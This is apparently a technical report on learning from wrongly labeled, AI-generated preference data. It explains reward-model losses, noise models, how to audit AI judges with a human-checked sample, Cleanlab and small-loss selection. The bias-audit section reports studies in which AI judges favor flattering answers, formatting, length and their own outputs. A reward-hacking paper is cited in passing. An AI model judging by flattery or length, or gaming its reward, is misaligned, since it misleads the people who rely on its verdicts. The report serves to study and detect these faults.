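# Noisy-label learning methods for untrusted AI-generated preference data

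## AI-labeled preference data and the ways labels can be wrong

Large language models are usually trained on comparisons between responses late in their training. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as better. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a network that scores individual responses, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Human annotators label the pairs in the original method, but another language model now often does it, mostly because it costs less. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of an AI label at less than a tenth of that of a human label.

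Some of those labels are wrong, and whoever holds the data usually does not know which. Learning with noisy labels is the branch of machine learning that deals with this problem, and it developed mainly around image classification. Some methods train only on the examples whose labels a model assigns the highest probability. Others alter the loss function so that errors cancel on average, or give doubtful examples a smaller weight. All of them assume something about how the errors arise, so this report covers the errors before the methods.

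The labeler is the person or system that wrote the label, here usually a language model. The student is the model that trains on the labels.

### How a language model labels a pair

Lee and colleagues gave their labeler a prompt containing instructions, optionally a few worked examples, the text with two candidate responses, and a closing cue such as "Preferred Response=". They took the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to sum to one. This gives a soft label, such as 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second. A hard label records only which response has the higher probability. Because the order of the responses can affect the result, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

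With the best prompts, these labels matched the human label on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of pairs about helpfulness and 72% of pairs about harmlessness. Human annotators agree with one another on 73–77% of pairs in the same summary data. The 78% figure is probably a little high, because Lee and colleagues tested only on summaries where the human had been confident. The size of the labeler also mattered a great deal. The smallest model they tried matched the human label on 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

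Many current pipelines have a judge model score each response separately instead of comparing two responses directly. For the Japanese and English models in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled four responses per prompt from the model they were about to train, and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The developers kept a helpfulness pair only if the top score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2. To limit length bias, they also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. About 155,000 pairs remained for the smaller of the two models, including a small set that the judge scored for safety.

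AI labeling is now common in public preference datasets. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), GPT-4o rated the answers used to build Tulu 3's preference pairs, and a language model judged half of the pairs for OLMo 3. In the other half of OLMo 3's pairs, a response from Qwen 3 32B is labeled as chosen and one from a much smaller model as rejected, without any judgment of the responses themselves. These labels are wrong whenever the smaller model gives the better answer.

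Rules for building pairs can also put a pattern into the labels that no judge intended. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) collected no human preferences, used Gemini 3.5 Flash to score its model's own answers, and then required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one. The longer answer is therefore labeled as better in every pair, regardless of the quality of the individual verdicts. LLM-jp-4's filter works in the opposite direction, but it removes only large differences in length.

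### From labels to scores

A reward model never sees a correct score. It sees only which of two responses won, so training needs a rule that connects scores to wins. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state in its standard form. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), then

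P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Only the difference d between the two scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Training minimizes the log loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs.

If a reward model scores response A at 1.5 and response B at 0.5, the score difference d is 1 and the predicted probability that A wins is 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the label favors A, and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if it favors B. So when the model already orders a pair correctly, a wrong label produces a larger loss than a right one. The wrong label also has more influence on the next update, because the size of the gradient with respect to d is one minus the probability that the model gave to the labeled winner, which is 0.27 for the right label and 0.73 for the wrong one. A soft label mixes the two losses in proportion. With a label of 0.6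 for A, the loss is lowest where d is about 0.41, so a soft label close to 0.5 trains the model toward only a small gap between the scores.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same log loss to the language model itself, without a separate reward model. Each response's score is a constant times the log of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. Wrong labels affect the loss in the same way, but they now change the language model directly.

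Under the Bradley–Terry model, 27% of labels go against the higher-scoring response at d = 1, even if no one makes an error, because people disagree on close calls. This makes a "wrong label" hard to define for preferences. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing, for each pair, the probability that a human picks the first response with the probability that the AI does, and it defines bias as any difference between the two. Most of the literature on noisy labels assumes a single true label per example. That assumption is easier to work with, and it is tolerable as long as one remembers that a pair on which people split 55 to 45 has no meaningful true label.

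### Three models of label noise

Write x for the content of a pair (the prompt and both responses), z for the true label and z̃ for the label in the dataset. Here z is 1 if the response stored first is better and 2 if the response stored second is. The standard noise models, which Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, set out for any number of classes, differ in what the probability of a flip may depend on:

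- Uniform noise: P(z̃ ≠ z | z, x) = ρ. Every label has the same chance of a flip.
- Class-conditional noise: P(z̃ ≠ z | z, x) = ρ(z). The chance depends on the true label and on nothing else about the example.
- Instance-dependent noise: P(z̃ ≠ z | z, x) = ρ(z, x). The chance depends on the content too.

Class-conditional noise is a reasonable assumption for image labels. Annotators may mistake trucks for cars more often than frogs for ships, and a table of error rates for each pair of true and given classes describes much of the labeling error. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (Gui, Wang and Tian, 2021) calls the assumption an approximation to real label noise, and many correction methods start from it.

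For preference pairs, the table reduces to a single number. Unlike "truck" and "frog", the labels "first" and "second" only give a response's position. Suppose that after labeling, someone randomizes the order of each pair with a fair coin and moves the label along with its response. The coin flip is independent of whether the labeler erred, so the error rate is the same whether the better response ends up first or second. Hence ρ(1) = ρ(2) = ρ, and class-conditional noise becomes uniform noise.

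*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) defines a model as having position bias when its probability of preferring A over B depends on which is shown first. If a labeler errs on 10% of pairs when the better response comes first and on 30% when it comes second, a dataset that keeps the order of presentation has two flip rates. If half the pairs had the better response first and the owner reshuffles them before training, independently of the order the labeler saw, the flip rate is 20% in both positions. *FinTrace* (2026) randomized the order at labeling time, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared pairs of financial tool-use records. This keeps position bias from favoring one source of responses over another, but it does not remove the errors that the bias causes.

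For shuffled pairs, then, the noise is either uniform or instance-dependent. Experiments on reward models rely heavily on uniform noise. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard protocol, which swaps the chosen and rejected responses in a fixed share of pairs picked at random. The noise in actual preference data is probably different. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes it as typically instance-dependent, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

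The best-controlled evidence on real errors comes from images. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had three paid workers label each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes with known true labels. A single worker's labels were wrong for about 18% of the images. The researchers grouped similar-looking images within each true class and compared the groups' error patterns with those of artificial class-conditional noise that had the same overall error rates. The patterns differed far beyond chance (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). An ordinary network's test accuracy was 4 to 9 points lower after training with the human errors than with the artificial ones, though the gap was only about one point on the 100-class version of the data.

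Instance-dependent noise takes two forms, which affect a student model very differently. In the first, hard pairs have a higher flip rate than easy pairs, perhaps 40% against 5%, but the right label is still the more common one on every kind of pair. In the second, the labeler is wrong most of the time on some recognizable kind of pair. For instance, a labeler that favors long answers will tend to be wrong on pairs where the short answer is better. Errors that follow a pattern a student could learn are systematic errors. They are the main worry with AI labelers, whose known biases include length, position and a preference for text like their own.

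Self-generated labels are labels written by the student itself or by a closely related model. Their errors could take any of the three forms, but in practice they are probably instance-dependent and awkward to handle, because a model that misjudges a pair as labeler is likely to misjudge it again as student. LLM-jp-4 trained on its own responses, but its labels were not self-generated because a different model scored those responses. Lee and colleagues tested self-generated labels on summaries, using a labeler of the same size and model family as the policy. Human raters still preferred the trained policy to its starting point 68% of the time, so such labels clearly have some value.

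### What networks fit first

Several noisy-label methods rely on the memorization effect, in which networks tend to fit regular patterns first and isolated wrong labels later. The gradients of the log loss show why this is plausible. Suppose an untrained reward model treats 100 very similar pairs as one, and 80 of them are labeled correctly and 20 wrongly. When the score difference d is 0, every label has a gradient of size 0.5, so the right labels contribute 40 units in one direction and the wrong ones 10 in the other, and d moves in the right direction. As d grows, the right labels have less influence. At d = 1.39, where the model predicts the right winner with probability 0.8, the two sides balance at 16 units each. From there the model can lower its loss only by finding details that distinguish the 20 wrongly labeled pairs from the others. A large network can find such details and memorize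 the errors if it makes enough passes through the data.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels in two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, with random ones. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the networks had fitted the training labels, then fell as they fitted the noise. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, replaced every MNIST training label with a randomly chosen wrong digit. Accuracy on test images fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network had learned the only pattern in those labels, which is that they never match the true digit.

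Those results all come from image data with artificial noise, and the effect is weaker or less consistent elsewhere. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorize human labeling errors more readily than artificial ones at the same rate, because people err on misleading images and their errors are somewhat regular. For language models, *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports the usual order on synthetic arithmetic problems: the models first gave the correct sums even for training items with wrong answers, and learned the wrong answers later. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), the order reversed: networks on arithmetic tasks fitted the wrong labels before the clean ones, and a similar order appeared on MNIST. Both of those results used full-batch training, in which every update draws on the whole dataset. Preference training normally uses small batches (256 pairs at a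 time for LLM-jp-4), so the reversal is a reason for caution but may not carry over.

Ordinary fine-tuning often tolerates moderate random label noise. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped labels in a dataset of reviews classified as positive or negative. With 20% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.6% for Llama-2 7B and from 94.4% to 90.7% for the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B. With 40% flipped, Qwen2-0.5B's accuracy fell to 57.7%. The paper also cites an earlier finding that BERT, an older language model, withstands synthetic label noise but degrades substantially under realistic, instance-dependent noise.

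### The running example

We will compare the methods on one small dataset of 1,000 preference pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer. The longer answer is truly better in 800 pairs and the shorter one in 200. The student receives both answers in full, so it can use length as well as whatever else makes an answer good.

In World A the labeler flips 20% of the labels at random. In World B it always picks the longer answer. The counts below assume that World A's flips fall in exact proportion.

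| True state of the pair | Pairs | World A: label picks longer | World A: label picks shorter | World B: label picks longer | World B: label picks shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is better | 800 | 640 | 160 | 800 | 0 |
| Shorter answer is better | 200 | 40 | 160 | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 680 | 320 | 1,000 | 0 |

Both labelers are right on 800 pairs, an accuracy of 80%, close to the 78% that Lee and colleagues measured on summaries. The noise in World A is uniform, but its labels are not equally reliable. A label for the longer answer is right 640 times out of 680, while a label for the shorter answer is right only half the time, because the shorter answer is rarely the better one.

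The errors in World B are entirely systematic. The flip probability is 0 where the longer answer is better and 1 where the shorter one is. The 200 wrong labels follow the same simple rule as the 800 right ones, so there are no isolated errors for a network to memorize late in training. But if the owner of the data shuffles the pairs and tabulates errors by slot, the flip rate is about 20% for both "first is better" and "second is better", the same as in World A.

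## Auditing the labels before choosing a method

The labelers in World A and World B make the same number of errors, but a method that repairs one dataset may not help the other. Before choosing a method, the owner of the data needs to know how many labels are wrong and on which kinds of pairs. Finding this out requires some labels that people have checked.

### Checking a sample

The owner starts by building a trusted sample, drawing pairs at random and asking people to judge them without seeing the AI's labels. Suppose the sample contains 200 pairs and the AI's label is wrong on 40 of them. The estimated error rate is 20%, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 20% plus or minus 5.5 points. A 20% error rate is expected in both World A and World B, so the owner cannot use the overall rate to distinguish them.

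The owner then measures the error rate again within groups that a suspected bias would affect differently. To check for length bias, the owner separates the pairs where the checkers preferred the longer answer from those where they preferred the shorter one. A labeler with no length bias should have about the same error rate in both groups.

| Group in the trusted sample | Pairs | Expected errors, World A | Expected errors, World B |
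|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is better | 160 | 32 (20%) | 0 (0%) |
| Shorter answer is better | 40 | 8 (20%) | 40 (100%) |
| All pairs | 200 | 40 (20%) | 40 (20%) |

Checking 40 pairs is enough to detect a bias this extreme. Eight errors in 40 give an estimated error rate of 20%, plus or minus 12 points, while 40 errors in 40 give an estimate above 91%. Detecting a weaker bias requires checking more pairs. If the true error rate is 20% in both groups, the measured gap between them will still vary by about 14 points either way with 200 checked pairs, and by about 6 points with 1,000.

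The same split works for other suspected biases. The owner can compare pairs where the better answer has more formatting with pairs where it has less, or do the same for flattery or for which model wrote the answer. Splitting by position requires a record of the order in which the labeler saw the answers. Long answers tend to have more lists and headings, so an apparent length bias may really be a formatting bias. Comparing pairs with similar formatting helps when testing length. Testing ten unrelated features at the usual 5% level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

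Checkers' errors can make a labeler with no length bias appear to have one. Suppose the checkers are wrong on a random 10% of pairs in World A. They will then mark the shorter answer as better in about 52 of the 200 pairs, 36 of them correctly and 16 incorrectly. The AI's label disagrees with theirs on 20 of those 52 pairs (38%) and on 32 of the other 148 (22%). The gap arises because the checkers' mistakes make up a larger share of the smaller group. Taking the majority of three independent votes on each pair would cut the checkers' error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

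The owner can also detect World B with Cohen's κ, a standard measure of agreement corrected for chance, if each verdict is recorded as "longer" or "shorter". κ is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement depends on how often each side gives each verdict. In World B the labeler always picks the longer answer and the checkers pick it 80% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.8, the same as observed agreement, and κ is 0. In World A, κ is 0.49. If the owner instead records verdicts as "first" or "second" after shuffling, κ is 0.6 in both worlds.

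*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 AI judges with human experts on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers. Raw agreement was 79% to 85%, but κ, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51.

### Which biases to look for

Length is the obvious bias to check for, and the evidence on it is mixed. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 Guardian science articles and four models judge the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that had a winner. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the slightly longer one won only 57%. The 74% probably reflects some real advantage, since longer summaries can cover more of the article.

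Controlled pairs separate length from quality better. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used a model to expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts, then had five judges compare the two versions. The score was the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. So an audit should not assume the direction of a judge's length bias.

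Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. In human-labeled pairs, they had a model lengthen the worse answer and shorten the better one while keeping the content as similar as possible. They then measured the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong. Across 18 judges, this share ranged from 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 74% for Auto-J 13B, a smaller model fine-tuned for judging.

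Norman and colleagues, however, found a correlation below 0.011 between length and verdict for each of their 21 judges. This is surprisingly low, because longer answers are often somewhat better, so even a fair judge would show some correlation. Their measure uses ordinary answers, which do not separate the effect of length from that of quality, so the result is a weak reason to leave length out of an audit.

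Position bias varies a great deal between judges. Norman and colleagues showed judges each MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Zarei and colleagues found that 24% to 53% of verdicts on length-matched summaries reversed when the order did, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Judges usually favored the summary next to the article in the prompt. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they detect little difference in quality. If so, many position errors occur on close pairs, where a wrong label does less harm.

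Anyone with access to the labeler can run the order test without human labels. If one answer is better, at least one of two contradictory verdicts must be wrong. But consistent verdicts may be wrong too. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts each time Norman and colleagues repeated a comparison, yet both had a position bias above 10 points. World B's labeler always picks the longer answer, so it would be perfectly consistent when comparisons are repeated or the answers are swapped.

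Formatting and flattery get less attention, although the measured gaps between models and people are large. On pairs with the same content, four of Soumik's five judges chose the version with markdown formatting 73–97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time, close to the 57% for two human annotators, though the human figure is rough because it comes from 30 pairs.

To test for flattery, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025). A language model rewrote the answers so that one version in each pair agreed with the user much more eagerly, and three people voted on each pair. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose it about 75–85% of the time.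 Four trained reward models did not show this gap, though they conflicted with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vague claims. An audit of AI labels should therefore check for a bias toward flattery wherever prompts contain users' opinions. It should also record which model wrote each answer, since some judges favor their own outputs.

A judge can be highly accurate and still be biased. Zhou and colleagues distinguish errors, where a judge lacks the knowledge to see that an answer is wrong, from biases, where an irrelevant feature changes the verdict. Two of the reward models they tested were about 83% accurate on unaltered pairs, but adding irrelevant features overturned 11% of one model's correct verdicts and 23% of the other's.

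Bias measurements are also easy to get wrong. Soumik originally treated the first answer in each pair as the longer one, but it was longer in only 34 of the 50 pairs. Scoring by actual length changed the results, but one passage of the paper still describes all five judges as preferring short answers, which the corrected numbers contradict.

A model used to mark which answers show a bias makes errors of its own. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added typos, slang and missing punctuation to 3,822 responses and asked four models whether each response supported a stereotype. Verdicts changed from neutral to biased up to 120 times as often as the reverse. The study concerns social bias, but an owner who has a model tag answers as flattering or vague should also check a sample of those tags by hand.

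### What the labels alone cannot show

Human checking is the expensive part of an audit, but in general no method can replace it by finding the errors from the labels alone. A third version of the running example, World C, shows why. In World C, people really do prefer the longer answer in all 1,000 pairs. The labeler picks the longer answer every time, as in World B, but here every label is right.

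World C has the same prompts, answers and labels as World B, so any method that takes only these as input must give the same output in both. If it correctly flags the 200 wrong labels in World B, it flags the same 200 labels in World C, where they are right. Training likewise produces the same student in both worlds, but its accuracy differs. A student that learns to prefer length orders 80% of pairs correctly in World B and 100% in World C, while one that ignores length and learns whatever else makes an answer good in World B orders 100% correctly there and 80% in World C.

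In symbols, let q(x) be the probability that the longer answer in pair x is truly better, and let ρ(x) be the probability of a flip, taken for simplicity to be the same whichever answer is better. Then

P(label picks the longer answer) = q(x)(1 − ρ(x)) + (1 − q(x))ρ(x).

The labels can be used to estimate only the left side, and many combinations of q and ρ produce the same value. If 68% of the labels on a group of similar pairs favor the longer answer, q could be 0.8 with a flip rate of 20%, as in World A, or 0.68 with no errors. If all the labels favor the longer answer, q could be 1 with no labels flipped or 0 with every label flipped.

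This problem is well known for instance-dependent noise. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) state in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* that the flip rates are unidentifiable, and they add the assumption that similar examples have similar flip rates. According to *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021), other methods assume an upper bound on the noise, assume that an example's flip rates depend on its parts, or require extra information about the rates. The similarity assumption does not help with World B. The labeler there already follows one rule on every pair, and it could be the same labeler as in World C, with only people's preferences differing between the two worlds.

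Collecting more AI labels helps only under certain conditions. *InstanT* (2023) includes a theorem that three informative noisy labels per example are necessary and sufficient to identify that example's flip rates. Labels are informative if the table of flip probabilities has full rank, which for two classes means that the chance of each label depends on which answer is truly better. World B's labeler picks the longer answer whichever one is truly better, so collecting more than one of its labels per example doesn't help. Adding other AI labelers could help, but less if they share the same bias.

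A small trusted sample can distinguish World B from World C. World C has no errors, but if the owner checks 20 random pairs in World B, the chance of finding no error is only 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

The alternative is to assume which features the student learns most easily. If it learns accuracy and clarity more readily than length, its early disagreements with the labels will point to real errors in World B but to correct labels in World C. The assumption looks doubtful for length anyway, since length is one of the easiest features for a network to learn.

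### Testing whether the errors are predictable

Once the owner has an error rate from the trusted sample, held-out predictions can show whether the noise is class-conditional. If it is, even a model that knew every true class could do no better than guess the most common given label for that class. Its error rate on held-out noisy labels would be at least

1 − Σₚ wₚ maxᵩ Mₚᵩ,

where wₚ is the share of examples in true class p and Mₚᵩ is the probability that such an example gets label q. A model that beats this limit by more than chance allows must have learned to predict some of the errors.

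Chen, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, applied the test to Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing images in 14 classes with naturally noisy labels. They estimated the table of error rates from a subset with corrected labels, which put the minimum error at 38.17%. They then trained a network on 500,000 images and tested it on the rest, where its error on the noisy labels was 16.05%. (The paper calls this figure an accuracy in one place, but the calculation treats it as an error.) If the noise were class-conditional, the probability of an error this low would be below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰. The estimated table is less certain than such a tiny probability implies, but the gap between the two error rates is too large for this to matter much.

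For shuffled preference pairs, the limit is the error rate ρ, provided it is below one half. Even a perfect student disagrees with about 20% of held-out labels in World A, while a student that has learned to prefer length disagrees with none in World B. With 200 held-out pairs, the chance of a result that far below the limit under uniform noise is at most e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million. If the error rate is 14.5%, the low end of the trusted sample's interval, that bound rises to about 1 in 4,500, which is still convincing evidence against uniform noise.

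The test doesn't require guessing which bias is at work, so it can catch patterns that nobody thought to check, though it does not identify them. Frequent disagreement between the student and the held-out labels does not rule out systematic errors, since a weak student may disagree simply because it has learned little.

### Automatic error detection

Software can also search for individual wrong labels. The best-known approach is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, released as an open-source tool called Cleanlab. It can work with any classifier and involves three main steps:

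1. Train the classifier on part of the data and predict the labels of the rest, rotating the parts until every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over all examples that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Flag an example if the predicted probability of some other class reaches that class's threshold. If several do, the one with the highest probability counts as the likely true class.

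The thresholds allow for a classifier that is more confident about some classes than others. The method then scales the counts to estimate how often each true class receives each label. The user can remove the flagged examples and train again. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds the label errors exactly under certain conditions, and they state that it assumes class-conditional noise.

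In World A, Cleanlab can flag exactly the 200 wrong labels. Suppose the classifier has learned which answers are better and, because a fifth of the labels are flipped, gives the better answer a probability of 0.8. The threshold for each slot is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. On a wrongly labeled pair, the other slot has probability 0.8, so Cleanlab flags the label. On a correctly labeled pair, the other slot has probability 0.2, so Cleanlab doesn't flag the label. In World B, a classifier that has learned to favor longer answers predicts every label with near certainty, so Cleanlab flags none of them, although 200 are wrong. It also flags none in World C, where none are wrong.

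That ambiguity matters for reading the shares that *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports for five public preference datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Examples | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and AI | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
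| HH-RLHF | Humans | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | Humans | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The paper calls these shares estimated noise ratios, but they are hard to compare with error rates on pairs because its experiments score single responses. For PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, the experiments also split ratings into two classes at the median, so a flagged response may have a rating close to the median.

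A high share of flagged labels can also be misleading. If a classifier's predictions were unrelated to the labels, Cleanlab would flag about half of a balanced two-class dataset. SHP's 47.77% may mean that the classifier could hardly predict the labels, not that half of them are wrong.

UltraFeedback's 6.09% is the most relevant figure for AI labels, and it looks low. The judges that Norman and colleagues tested disagreed with human experts on 15–21% of MT-Bench comparisons, although the tasks differ, so the comparison is rough. A labeler with consistent biases would produce this kind of gap, because the classifier learns the biases too. A labeler that made few errors would also produce a low share, so we can't tell from the share alone which explanation is right.

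The trusted sample can show whether Cleanlab is missing label errors. If people find errors in 20% of the sample's pairs and Cleanlab flags only 2% of the dataset, the classifier has probably learned to repeat most of the errors. If Cleanlab flags about 20%, the owner should still check how many of the sample's mislabeled pairs it flagged.

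## Selecting pairs by small loss, with one network or two

Cleanlab looks for wrong labels before the owner trains the final model, while small-loss selection looks for them during training, using the student's own losses. Because of the memorization effect, a label that still has a high loss early in training is more likely than average to be wrong, so the student trains on the pairs with low losses and skips the others.

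### The procedure

For a reward model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train on all pairs for a short warm-up, long enough for the scores to carry some information but too short for the model to memorize errors.
2. Compute the log loss of every pair, using the label in the dataset, and rank the pairs by loss.
3. Keep the pairs with the smallest losses, usually a share close to one minus the error rate.
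4. Train on the kept pairs, then return to step 2. A pair that the student skipped in one round may come back in the next.

This can help even when the student is mediocre. Suppose that in World A a warmed-up reward model orders 90% of pairs correctly, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the labeler's. A loss below log 2, or about 0.69, means that the model gives the labeled winner the higher score. If the owner keeps only the pairs below that line, 720 of the 800 right labels stay and so do 20 of the 200 wrong ones. The share of right labels rises from 80% to 97%. In general, if the model orders a share a of the pairs correctly and the error rate is ρ, the share of right labels among the kept pairs is

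(1 − ρ)a / [(1 − ρ)a + ρ(1 − a)].

With a = 0.7 the share is still 90%. With a = 0.5 the model is guessing, and the share stays at 80%.

However, the owner also loses 80 correctly labeled pairs. The model orders these pairs wrongly, so it probably had the most to learn from them. Since a preference label has only two possible values, the owner could flip the 260 rejected labels instead of dropping them. This would give 1,000 pairs with 90% of the labels right, compared with 740 pairs and 97% if the rejected pairs are dropped.

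The cutoff at log 2 also has some theoretical support. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that, under idealized conditions, at some point early in training every correct label has a loss of at most log 2 and every wrong label has a loss of at least log 2.

### Why a small loss suggests a right label

Gui and colleagues prove a more general result. Let Tᵢⱼ be the probability that an example of true class i receives label j. Their theorem has three conditions:

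- The noise is class-conditional, so the same table T describes the errors on every example.
- T is diagonally dominant, meaning that each Tᵢᵢ is larger than every other entry in its row and its column.
- The network minimizes the expected log loss on the noisy data, or comes close to doing so.

Under these conditions, when two examples have the same given label and it is correct for only one of them, that example has the smaller loss.

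The log loss is lowest when the network's predicted probability for each label equals the actual probability of seeing that label on that example. Under class-conditional noise, the probability of seeing label j on an example of true class i is Tᵢⱼ. An example labelled j therefore has a loss of −log Tⱼⱼ if the label is right and −log Tᵢⱼ if the true class is some other class i. Diagonal dominance makes Tⱼⱼ larger than Tᵢⱼ, so among examples labelled j, those with the right label have the smaller loss.

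For shuffled preference pairs, T has 1 − ρ on the diagonal and ρ elsewhere, so the dominance condition only requires an error rate below one half. In World A, the best possible network gives right labels a probability of 0.8 and a loss of 0.22, and wrong labels a probability of 0.2 and a loss of 1.61. An imperfect network still gives right labels the smaller loss if every predicted probability is off by less than half the gap between 1 − ρ and ρ. That limit is 0.3 in World A.

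A network trained on limited data will miss that target on some pairs. Gui and colleagues expect the condition to hold for part of the data, which is enough to select some clean examples. When they trained on larger shares of a noisy version of CIFAR-10, the gap between the losses of right and wrong labels grew, and a smaller share of the selected examples had wrong labels. They then broke the dominance condition by changing 50% or 60% of each class's labels to the next class, and some wrong labels had smaller losses than right ones.

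The proof fails for instance-dependent noise at the step that replaces P(z̃ | z, x), the chance of a label given the true label and the content, with P(z̃ | z). If errors depend on the content, the best network gives a right label on pair x₁ a probability of 1 − ρ(x₁) and a wrong label on pair x₂ a probability of ρ(x₂). The right label has the smaller loss only if

1 − ρ(x₁) > ρ(x₂).

This inequality still holds if the labeler is right more often than wrong on every kind of pair. Suppose the flip rate is 40% on hard pairs and 5% on easy ones. Right labels then have a probability of at least 0.6 and wrong labels at most 0.4, so right labels still rank above wrong ones, but the network's predictions now have to be accurate to within 0.1 instead of 0.3.

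Systematic errors can reverse the ranking, so that right labels have higher losses than wrong ones. For example, a labeler slightly milder than World B's might always be right when the longer answer is better, but still pick the longer answer 70% of the time when the shorter one is better. On the 1,000 pairs, it makes 140 errors. The best network has a loss of 0 on the 800 pairs where the longer answer is better. On the other 200, it has a loss of 0.36 on each of the 140 wrong labels and 1.20 on each of the 60 right ones. If the owner drops the 140 pairs with the highest losses, they remove all 60 right labels for the shorter answer but only 80 of the wrong labels. Label accuracy rises from 86% to 93%, but every remaining label picks the longer answer.

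Song and colleagues say that most selection methods generally work well under instance-dependent noise, because they do not assume that errors are independent of content. They add that performance can still be considerably worse than under uniform noise, because the losses of right and wrong labels overlap. Selection needs no table of error rates, but whether its ranking can be trusted still depends on how the errors arise. The claim that these methods generally work well therefore holds at best when wrong labels are a minority on every kind of pair.

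Selection can fail on rare kinds of examples, even with 20% instance-dependent noise. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested co-teaching, the two-network method described below, on DermaMNIST, a skin-image dataset. Right labels tended to have much lower losses than wrong ones in the largest class, but in two of the smaller classes they had higher losses than most of the wrong labels. In the running example, the rare pairs are those where the shorter answer is better, and the right labels on those pairs are the ones the owner most needs to keep.

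The accuracy of small-loss selection also depends on when in training it is done. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) used loss to separate clean from mislabeled CIFAR-10 images under 40% instance-dependent noise. At the best of three thresholds, the F-score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.49 after 10 epochs (passes through the data) to 0.29 after 60.

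Pretrained models may make the losses of right and wrong labels harder to separate, even with artificial noise. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) trained a small classifier on features from DINOv2, a pretrained image model whose weights stayed fixed. The two loss distributions overlapped by 53% to 61%, where 100% would mean they were identical. The overlap grew when more labels were wrong and when the errors were between similar classes.

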